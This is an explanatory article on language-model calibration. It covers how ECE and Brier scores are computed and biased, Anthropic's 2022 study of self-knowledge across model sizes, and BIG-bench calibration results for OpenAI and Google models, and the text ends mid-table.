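# Are larger language models better calibrated? Tests across model families

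## What calibration means and how it is measured in language models

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches the share of those answers that are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, 80 of them should be correct. A model that gets only 70 right is overconfident, and one that gets 90 right is underconfident. In a perfectly calibrated model, answers given with confidence p are right with probability p, for every value of p.

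Calibration is a property of large sets of answers and is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. However, its confidence does not help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong.

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and is now usually in the billions. Developers first train the network only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Most developers then train it further to produce a tuned model. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example instructions and responses. In reinforcement learning from human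 feedback (RLHF), it learns to produce responses that people prefer. The chat assistants that the public uses are all tuned models. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, such as the 8 billion and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that calibration improved with size in Anthropic's model family. Developers' own documents offer little evidence on whether this holds more widely. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Llama 3 and Qwen3, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. The evidence therefore comes mostly from shared benchmarks and separate studies, which obtain and score models'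 confidence in different ways.

### Where the confidence comes from

The most direct source of a model's confidence is its output probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When a multiple-choice prompt lists lettered options and asks for one letter, a researcher can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to sum to 1. The highest of the four is the model's confidence in its answer.

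Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36, and every further token lowers the figure. Many researchers correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which is about 0.71 here. The probability also depends on wording. In an example from *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), the correct answer was "devoted", but the model assigned that word a probability of 0.04 and the paraphrase "dedicated" 0.94. Kadavath and colleagues avoid this problem by showing the model a question with a proposed answer and reading the probability it assigns to the answer being true, which they call P(True).

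Researchers can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 replies name the same city, the confidence in that city is 0.7. This method relies on the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers (*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, 2025). It doesn't require access to output probabilities, which many commercial systems withhold, but it assigns a confidence of 1.0 to a wrong answer if the model repeats it in all 20 replies.

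Finally, researchers can ask the model to state its confidence, as a number ("80%") or a phrase ("fairly sure"). This method works with any chat system, and stated confidence is the only one of these signals that an ordinary user sees.

A model can do well on one of these signals and badly on another, and each signal can also change with the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open tuned models fixed and measured their probabilities, changing only the text before each answer. The average length-corrected probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change alone reversed whether the output probability or the stated confidence was better calibrated. A difference between two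 studies of different models may therefore be due partly to the models and partly to the prompts.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Once every answer has a confidence and a mark of right or wrong, the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

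ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin, and N is the total number of answers. Lower values mean better calibration, and zero is perfect.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 40 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 25 of them (50%) are right. The model is overconfident in both bins, with confidence exceeding accuracy by 0.10. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

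The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging probability forecasts, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (c − y)²

Here c is the confidence in an answer, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the example, the 40 right answers at 0.9 confidence add 0.01 each, and the 10 wrong ones add 0.81 each. The 25 right answers at 0.6 add 0.16 each, and the 25 wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 21.5, which divided by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.215, where lower is again better.

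The two measures come apart if the same 100 answers carry different confidences:

| Confidence given to the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to the first 50, 0.6 to the other 50 | 0.10 | 0.215 |
| 0.8 to the first 50, 0.5 to the other 50 | 0 | 0.205 |
| 0.65 to all 100 | 0 | 0.2275 |

The second and third rows both have an ECE of zero, but the second separates a more reliable half of the answers from a less reliable half, while the third gives every answer a confidence of 65%, the overall accuracy. The third row has the worst Brier score, below even the overconfident model in the first row. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) note in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that the Brier score can be broken into a sum of parts, including calibration error and a part that depends on how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A low ECE therefore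 supports a narrower claim than a low Brier score does, and a model can more easily achieve it without separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Why published values of ECE are hard to compare

The formula doesn't specify how to draw the bins. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. The choice matters most when a model gives nearly all its answers high confidence. Most answers then fall into one equal-width bin, where overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out, as Nixon and colleagues warn. For example, a model might give 50 answers with a confidence of 0.92, all of them right, and 50 with a confidence of 0.98, of which 45 are right. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 answers fall into the same bin, which has an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy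 of 95%, so the ECE is zero. Two bins of 50 answers each separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.08.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. For question answering, *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) reports little difference between the two kinds of bin. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports ECE for two language models with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins, and the pattern across languages is the same each time. Llama 3's ECE outside English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% with ten or more bins. Differences that small could reverse a gap of a point or less between models, but not a large one.

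A second choice, whether to score only the option with the highest probability on a multiple-choice question or treat all the options as separate predictions, has larger effects. Suppose a model always gives 0.7 to its top answer among four options and 0.1 to each of the others, and its top answer is right 60% of the time. If only the top answer is scored, the ECE is 0.10. If all the options are scored, a quarter of the predictions have a gap of 0.10, and the remaining three quarters, at 0.1, are right 13.3% of the time, a gap of 0.033, so the ECE is 0.05. Kadavath and colleagues compute ECE on the top answer and use all the options in their charts, whereas Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compute it over all four options in ten bins of equal width. A label such as "ECE (10-bin)", which appears in *Holistic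 Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), specifies the number of bins but not the other choices.

The number of questions also matters, since small samples push ECE upward. In a bin of 20 answers at a confidence of 0.7, a perfectly calibrated model gets 14 right on average, but in any one test it may get 12 or 17. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. The expected gap in such a bin is about 0.08, so a perfectly calibrated model tested on 200 answers in ten such bins would have an ECE of about 0.08. With 2,000 answers, the ECE would drop to about 0.026. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins of equal width, and found that the measured ECE was systematically well above zero. Using bins with equal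 numbers of answers reduced the bias.

This bias matters when comparing models of different sizes because it is smaller for more accurate models. With 20 answers in a bin, the expected gap from chance alone is about 0.08 at 70% accuracy but under 0.04 at 95%. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that, because of this bias, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate image classifiers in a set had higher or lower ECE. On a small test set, a large, accurate model can therefore have a lower ECE than a small one even when the two are equally well calibrated.

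### How accuracy gets into the score

Even with unlimited data, ECE changes with accuracy. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, as some chat models nearly do when asked to state a number, has an ECE of 0.30 at 60% accuracy. If a larger version reaches 80% accuracy and still gives every answer 0.9, its ECE falls by two thirds, to 0.10.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, put this in general form. For a model with fixed confidence q and accuracy a,

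ECE = |a − q| and Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q).

Switching to the Brier score does not remove the problem, because with q fixed at 0.9, the score still falls from 0.33 to 0.17 as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The improvement is real in the sense that a user who takes 0.9 at face value is misled less often by the larger model. But it does not show that the larger model is any better at judging its own answers.

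Weak models can also get good calibration scores. A model that guesses among four options and gives each of them 25% is right a quarter of the time, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score on the chosen answer is 0.1875, lower than any in the table above. *Beyond the Final Layer* reports that Llama 3 had an accuracy of 23.1% and an average confidence of 23.2% on four-option questions in Chinese. ECE and the Brier score led to conflicting conclusions, and the paper advises against interpreting either when accuracy is at or below chance. Small models often score near chance on hard tests, so a low ECE for a small model may mean only that it was guessing with low confidence.

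Yang and colleagues tried to remove the effect of accuracy from the comparison. One of their methods reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. To bring a model from 80% down to 60%, each right answer counts 0.75 times and each wrong answer twice. Applied to the two models that always give 0.9, this yields an ECE of 0.30 for both, as intended. They then compared smaller and larger versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on five datasets. The adjustments reversed the ranking of the smaller and larger models in 0% to 53% of cases, depending on the method and the source of the confidence. Part of the larger models' advantage in the raw scores therefore came from their higher accuracy.

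However, the correction can penalize a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a small model always gives 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, and a large one always gives 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but after reweighting to 60% accuracy, the large model has an ECE of 0.20. Reweighted scores are useful for checking whether a lead in ECE comes from accuracy alone, but they do not measure calibration in the ordinary sense. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, change the questions instead. They ask models to predict facts about individual people in US census data, such as whether someone with a given age and occupation earns more than $50,000. The description does not determine the answer, so even the best possible predictor must often give middling probabilities, and a model cannot become calibrated just by being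 nearly always right and confident throughout.

### Within one family or across many

There are two ways to ask whether larger models are better calibrated. A within-family trend follows the score from the smallest to the largest member of one family. A pooled comparison plots models from several families together and looks for a relation between size and score. The two can disagree. Here are two invented families, Alder and Birch:

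| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 billion parameters, ECE 0.10 | 3 billion, 0.08 | 10 billion, 0.06 |
| Birch | 30 billion, 0.20 | 100 billion, 0.17 | 300 billion, 0.14 |

In both families, ECE falls with each step up in size. But across all six models, the three smallest average 0.08 and the three largest average 0.17, so larger models appear to be worse calibrated. This is because the three largest are all Birch models, and something else about Birch, perhaps its tuning or training data, raises the ECE of every model in that family. With other numbers, pooling could mislead in the opposite direction, making size appear to help a lot when calibration doesn't improve with size in either family.

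The trend within a model family is better evidence of the effect of size than a comparison pooled across families, because fewer other factors vary. However, that trend usually rests on only two to four models and may not hold for models another developer trains differently. A pooled comparison covers more models, but any difference between developers can affect the result, including whether the models are base or tuned.

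### What was known before 2022

Earlier research gave no clear reason to expect larger models to be better calibrated, and the best-known result suggested the opposite. Guo and colleagues trained versions of ResNet, a common image classifier, on small pictures in 100 classes, varying first the number of layers and then the width of each layer. As the networks grew, they made fewer errors, but their ECE rose substantially. Guo and colleagues suggest that the training objective explains this, though they do not claim to have shown the cause. The objective penalises a network according to how little probability it gives the right class. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can lower the penalty further only by pushing those probabilities closer to 1. On their account, a larger network can push them further, and it also becomes more confident on new images without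 a matching rise in accuracy.

Minderer and colleagues later tested 180 image models from 16 families. They also measured calibration after temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities; a number above 1 lowers the confidence. Even with this correction, larger models had somewhat higher ECE in most families. In the BiT family, for example, ECE was 0.0185 for a smaller model and 0.0272 for a larger one when both were trained only on the standard ImageNet collection. On images unlike the training data, such as blurred or corrupted photographs, the larger models had lower ECE in most families. Calibration also differed considerably between families. Some of the newest designs combined high accuracy with low ECE, and neither size nor the amount of training data fully explained this. Minderer and colleagues therefore suspected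 that architecture, the way a network is built, plays a large part. A comparison that pooled old and new image models could easily have hidden the slight worsening of calibration with size within most families.

There was even less evidence for language models. Jiang and colleagues tested T5, which learned by restoring missing stretches of web text, and UnifiedQA, which is T5 after further training on question-answering datasets. Each came in versions with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, and the larger size was then the largest of any publicly available language model. They measured confidence by rescaling the output probabilities over the candidate answers, and calculated ECE over all the candidates.

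| Model and test | Accuracy, 3 billion | Accuracy, 11 billion | ECE, 3 billion | ECE, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, mixed multiple-choice sets | 31.3% | 35.9% | 0.231 | 0.206 |
| UnifiedQA, mixed multiple-choice sets | 76.9% | 81.6% | 0.095 | 0.067 |
| T5, harder multiple-choice test | 26.8% | 27.4% | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| UnifiedQA, harder multiple-choice test | 43.7% | 47.9% | 0.222 | 0.175 |

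The larger version had the lower ECE in every row. Jiang and colleagues noted that this contradicted the finding of Guo and colleagues. They suggested that a classifier trained on a limited set of images runs out of new examples and keeps raising its confidence on old ones. A language model is not limited by its supply of text in this way, so it can use extra capacity to better model the text and the facts in it. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, because they cover only two sizes of one model and accuracy rose with size in all four rows. Both versions of T5 were also still badly calibrated.

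## Anthropic's 2022 tests on one model family

Jiang and colleagues could compare only two sizes of T5, the larger with 11 billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, compared four sizes of model, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All were base models with the same architecture, and Anthropic trained each on 850 billion tokens. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the full series of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. Kadavath and colleagues left out the three smallest models because they did poorly on many of the tests.

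The multiple-choice questions came from five sources. The largest was BIG-bench, a collection of tasks contributed by many research groups. The team used all of its multiple-choice tasks. The other sources were MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and LogiQA (logical reasoning).

Each prompt gave the question, then all the lettered options, then the word "Answer:". One example asks who the first president of the United States was and offers (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. Because the prompt lists the options, the model doesn't have to divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Each answer is also a single token, so length has no effect. Calibration was worse in BIG-bench's default format, in which the model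 must write out the answer in full.

To calculate ECE, Kadavath and colleagues took only the top answer to each question and divided these answers into ten bins with equal numbers of answers. They also calculated a version that squares the gap in each bin before averaging, which gives more weight to large gaps. The trends looked much the same with both versions.

### Multiple-choice and true/false questions

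On BIG-bench, ECE fell as the models grew, both on the original multiple-choice questions and on a true/false version of them. Kadavath and colleagues report that calibration improved with size "in almost all cases". They give ECE by size only in charts, so the exact amount of the change is less clear than its direction. The largest models were also well calibrated on the other four test sets, including LogiQA, which was hard for language models at the time. TruthfulQA's creators had found that larger models gave less truthful answers, but that pattern did not appear in the lettered format.

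In the true/false version, Kadavath and colleagues took the correct answer to each question and one randomly chosen wrong answer, and asked the model separately whether each was true or false. This requires the model to estimate whether an answer is correct, whereas multiple choice only requires it to compare the options. For example, a model choosing among three presidents could give George Washington 95% because the other two are absurd, without any good estimate of whether "George Washington" is correct. The 52B model was well calibrated on this test too, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

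### Models judging their own answers

Kadavath and colleagues then replaced the ready-made answers with the models' own. The model answered an open question, and the researchers then measured P(True) for that answer. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), LAMBADA (filling in a missing word in a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (writing short programs) and a set of arithmetic problems.

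Judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging answers that someone else has written. A model's wrong answers are ones to which it gave a fair amount of probability, so they tend to be wrong in ways that it is bad at detecting. To measure this, the team had models of each size judge answers from models of every size. Answers from smaller models were easier to judge, whichever model did the judging. Larger models were better judges, even of their own answers, which were harder to judge.

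Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. On short-answer tasks, results improved further when the prompt showed the model five of its own answers to the same question before asking about one of them. The model can then consider, for example, whether most of the answers agree.

The calibration of P(True) depended heavily on the solved examples in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues call some of their P(True) tests zero-shot, which normally means that the prompt contains no solved examples, but the prompt in these tests included six that the team had written, the same six for every task. With this prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. On arithmetic, the 52B model gave almost all its answers a P(True) above 50%, whether they were right or wrong. With 20 solved examples from the task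 being tested, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated. Adding more examples improved calibration more than it improved the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that size is a poor guide to self-evaluation across models from different developers. Both measure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, it measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, not whether they are calibrated.

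Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On MMLU questions asked without the answer options, GPT-4.1 was right 55.8% of the time and Ministral 34.9%, but Ministral had the higher AUROC for P(True), 0.669 against 0.622. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 had the higher AUROC, 0.708 against 0.572. Across the five models, AUROC showed no consistent relation to size. This doesn't contradict the Anthropic result. Each model judged only its own answers, and weaker models' answers are easier to judge, so a larger model could be the better judge and still score no higher.

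*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared five small open models, two of them from the same family. On TruthfulQA, AUROC rose from 0.548 for the 1.5 billion parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 0.667 for the 7 billion parameter version. However, an 8 billion parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.494, which is no better than chance. A differently worded prompt raised the smaller Qwen model's score to 0.620.

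### Training a model to predict whether it knows

P(True) requires an answer to judge, so Kadavath and colleagues also tried to get a confidence from the question alone, which they call P(IK), for "I know". No prompt gave them a good estimate, so they trained the model to produce one. They had the model answer each TriviaQA question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then added a small output layer and trained the whole network to predict the label.

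On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated in the larger models and less so in the smallest. On other kinds of questions, it was often badly calibrated, usually because it was too low. The table gives results for the 52B model after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
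|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows that a model can be good at separating questions it can answer from those it can't, yet poorly calibrated. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked the arithmetic problems very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Training on arithmetic lowered the Brier score to 0.042. The worst result was on LAMBADA, where the trivia-trained model gave nearly every question a low P(IK). Its Brier score of 0.431 was well above the 0.25 it would have got by giving every question 50%. Larger models were better at separating questions on unfamiliar tasks, but size did not prevent this miscalibration.

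P(IK) did change sensibly when the prompt included extra information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52B model's P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

To test whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is for any model, the team trained two 12B models on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on the questions only it answered correctly and 0.408 on those only the other did. The corresponding averages for the second model were 0.477 and 0.409. So P(IK) contains some information about the individual model, but the difference is only five to seven percentage points.

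Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found a similar limit in open models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations just after it had read a trivia question. The classifier could predict success on other factual questions, such as those about cities or birth years, but was close to chance on GSM8K math problems. The signal was strongest in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. This supports the idea that larger models contain more usable information about their own success, but it doesn't show whether they are better calibrated, because the study measured AUROC, which doesn't test calibration.

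### "None of the above" and other failures

In another test, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which was then the correct answer whenever the original last option had been. On MMLU, accuracy dropped sharply and calibration for the last option became much worse. Even the 52B model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and increasing the solved examples from 5 to 20 did not help. This seriously limits the multiple-choice result, because it suggests that a model can give calibrated probabilities when comparing concrete options and still be bad at recognising that all of them are wrong.

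Later models have the same weakness. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models from several developers, with up to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU questions that still made sense with "none of the above" as an option. When it replaced the correct answer, accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50%, regardless of model size. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 90.1% to 60.3%. When it replaced a wrong answer, accuracy changed little. Tam and colleagues measured confidence only for GPT-4o mini. Its confidence in its chosen letter fell by about 0.03 on average when "none of the above" was correct, much less than accuracy typically fell across the models.

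On HumanEval, GSM8K and arithmetic, the Brier scores for P(True) did not fall steadily with size, although the larger models were clearly better at these tasks. This happened because the smaller models got almost everything wrong. Suppose a small model solves 1% of programming problems and gives every answer a P(True) of 0.01, for a Brier score of about 0.01. A larger model might solve half of the problems and, with perfect calibration, give half of its answers 0.8 and the rest 0.2. Its Brier score is 0.16, sixteen times as high, even though only its P(True) helps to find working programs. ECE doesn't solve this, since it would be zero for both models. Kadavath and colleagues make the same point about their calibration charts, in which some small models look well calibrated only because they predict failure every time.

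### Do solved examples improve calibration?

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration on BIG-bench improved when they added five solved examples to the prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues got a less favourable result with Meta's LLaMA base models in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023). They used zero to eight examples and computed ECE with ten bins. The table gives their results for the largest model they tested, which has 30 billion parameters.

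| Test | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, 8 examples | ECE, no examples | ECE, 1 example | ECE, 4 examples | ECE, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (topics of news stories) | 37.0% | 85.5% | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 67.2% | 75.2% | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 38.6% | 66.2% | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.206 | 0.191 |
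| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 35.6% | 65.3% | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.283 | 0.289 |

Accuracy rose on all four tests. ECE fell on AGNews, but on the other three tests it was higher with eight examples than with none. Zhang and colleagues report that ECE generally rises with the first few examples and then falls. The table omits four other tests because the paper gives conflicting figures for them. On SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), for example, the same model's ECE with eight examples is 0.080 in one place and 0.287 in another. One of the paper's tables lists the CommonsenseQA figures for OpenBookQA, apparently by mistake. The OpenBookQA figures above appear in two of its other tables.

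Several differences in method could explain the conflict. The most important is probably that, on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, the solved examples included written explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. The model had therefore already written an argument for one option when the researchers measured its confidence. In one case, the 30 billion parameter model wrote a short argument for a wrong answer and then gave that answer a probability of 0.97. Kadavath and colleagues measured confidence immediately after the question in their multiple-choice tests.

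Low accuracy also makes some of the zero-shot scores look better. CommonsenseQA has five options, so guessing gets 20%. Without examples, the 7 billion parameter LLaMA model got 22.4%, with an ECE of 0.070. With four examples, its accuracy rose to 40.6% and its ECE to 0.238. The first ECE was low mostly because the model was nearly guessing and had low confidence, so the increase does not mean that the examples ruined a good ability to judge its own answers.

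The tasks and the number of examples also differed. The answers on AGNews and RTE were category names or the words "True" and "False", not letters attached to visible options. Kadavath and colleagues compared zero examples with five, so their main comparison could not show a temporary rise at one or two. They also drew their examples from the test sets, while Zhang and colleagues used training sets. This probably matters less, because the examples in both studies resembled the questions being tested.

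More recent evidence falls between the two. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) reports that accuracy usually rises with more examples while ECE "only mildly improves". Choosing examples similar to the question, instead of at random, had a larger effect in at least one case, reducing ECE from 25.7% to 18.3% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Few-shot prompts therefore don't reliably improve calibration, and Anthropic's result is best read as applying to lettered questions that the model answers directly.

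### How strong the evidence about size is

The Anthropic study is a good test of the effect of size in some respects. Its largest model has 65 times as many parameters as its smallest, and all four models have the same architecture and were trained on the same amount of text. Differences between developers can distort a pooled comparison, but they cannot explain the trend here because all four models come from Anthropic.

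However, there are only four models, and Kadavath and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Two 12B models trained in the same way from different random starting points might differ somewhat in ECE, and without a second run it is impossible to know by how much. Comparing the two 12B models trained on different text could have shown how much the data matters, but the team used them only to study P(IK). Outside researchers couldn't fill these gaps. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note that the models were proprietary and that Anthropic released no code for the P(IK) method.

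The few-shot tests were also easier than many real uses because the solved examples came from the test sets. On BIG-bench, they came from the same task as the question, so the prompt showed the style of the questions and some typical answers. Someone with an unusual question rarely has five solved ones like it. All four model sizes got the same kind of help, so this alone can't produce a size trend, but larger models may have gained more from the examples.

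Rising accuracy is harder to rule out as an explanation. Accuracy and calibration both improved with size, and an overconfident model's ECE falls if it gets more answers right without becoming more confident. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the tasks in BIG-bench, which is some evidence against this explanation. But that result compares easy tasks with hard ones, rather than the same task across model sizes. Better accuracy in larger models could lower ECE on every task even if easy tasks had no lower ECE than hard ones. Some BIG-bench tasks also have few questions, which makes their ECE noisy and could hide a correlation. The study did not compare the models at equal accuracy, which Yang and colleagues later tried to do.

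The paper supports the claim that larger models were better calibrated among Anthropic's base models from 800M to 52B, on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. Showing that language models in general become better calibrated as they grow would require evidence from other families, and the LLaMA results give reason for caution. On AGNews with eight examples, ECE fell from 0.075 for the 7B model to 0.045 for the 13B model, but was 0.047 for the 30B model. On OpenBookQA with four examples, where the models explained their answers first, ECE rose with size, from 0.130 to 0.191 to 0.206.

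## BIG-bench's 2022 scores for OpenAI and Google models

Evidence from other model families came in the same year from BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), the project that had supplied most of Anthropic's multiple-choice questions. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared in 2022, describes its 204 tasks, contributed by 450 authors at 132 institutions. The tasks cover subjects such as linguistics, mathematics, biology, social bias and software development, and the project favoured ones that seemed too hard for the language models of the time. A team of human experts also did all the tasks to provide a baseline.

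*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (Norelli, 2023) describes a BIG-bench task that involves interpreting rules written in symbols. People solved it completely, while the models did no better than chance. No other task in BIG-bench had as wide a gap between people and models.

### The models and the main finding

Srivastava and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT models, Google's dense models and Google's sparse models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) analysed BIG-bench's public records and is the source of the details in the table. Google trained the BIG-G models for internal use.

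| Models | Developer | Released | Training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 300 billion tokens | 125 million to 175 billion |
| BIG-G dense | Google | June 2022 | 2.8 trillion tokens | 2 million to 137 billion |
| BIG-G sparse | Google | June 2022 | 2.8 trillion tokens | 51 million to 46 billion |

The range of sizes is much wider than in Anthropic's tests. The largest dense BIG-G model has nearly 70,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

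Srivastava and colleagues found that performance and calibration both improved with scale but were "poor in absolute terms". Performance was also poor compared with the human experts'. The three model classes performed very similarly, although the sparse models had some advantage.

*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) reproduces BIG-bench's chart of ECE on the multiple-choice tasks, without listing the values. It reports that ECE fell with scale within both the dense and the sparse model families. At any given amount of computation, the sparse models were better calibrated than the dense ones, and they roughly matched the calibration of dense models that used ten times as much computation.

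Comparing sparse and dense models by parameter count alone would be misleading, because a sparse model uses only some of its parameters on each token. If a layer has 32 experts and each token passes through one of them, the layer stores 32 times as many expert parameters as it uses on that token. A sparse model with 46 billion parameters does much less computation per token than a dense model with as many.

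The sparse models also provide some evidence on whether rising accuracy explains the fall in ECE. Fedus and colleagues report that the sparse models had an advantage of a factor of two in task performance and a factor of ten in calibration. If both factors refer to computation, a sparse model performed about as well as a dense model with twice its computation but was as well calibrated as one with ten times as much. Two models with similar performance could then have quite different ECE, so accuracy would not be the only influence. This is only suggestive, because the performance figure covers 161 tasks and the calibration figure covers only the multiple-choice ones.

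### How independent the test is

Two of the three model classes come from Google, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among models from three developers would be. The dense and sparse BIG-G models were trained on the same amount of text and the same kind of hardware, and the sparse design is the dense one with experts added. If something in Google's design or training methods made calibration improve with size, it would probably do so in both classes.

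Ye and colleagues found some evidence that the Google models have much in common. They trained a small neural network on BIG-bench's records to predict how well a given model would do on a given task. It predicted the BIG-G results more easily than those of other families. Ye and colleagues attribute this to similar training. They analyzed only task performance, but models that get similar things right may well be similarly calibrated.

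The public records also include results for PaLM, another Google family, and Gopher, from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google. These models differ in design but are not very independent of Google. OpenAI's models are the only ones in the table from a different company, and the evidence on their calibration is less detailed. Srivastava and colleagues summarize the finding for the models as a whole, while Fedus and colleagues describe the trend by dense and sparse design, not by developer.

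BIG-bench is not fully independent of the Anthropic study either. The two papers share ten authors, including Jared Kaplan, out of BIG-bench's 450. The shared questions matter more, because any peculiarity in them that favours larger models would affect both results. BIG-bench therefore tests whether the trend extends to other models, but not to other questions.

### The same question in two formats

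Although the questions were largely the same, the prompts were different. Kadavath and colleagues show how one question looks in BIG-bench's default format and in their own lettered format:

| Part of the prompt | BIG-bench default | Anthropic's lettered format |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Question: Who was the first president of the United States? | Question: Who was the first president of the United States? Choices: |
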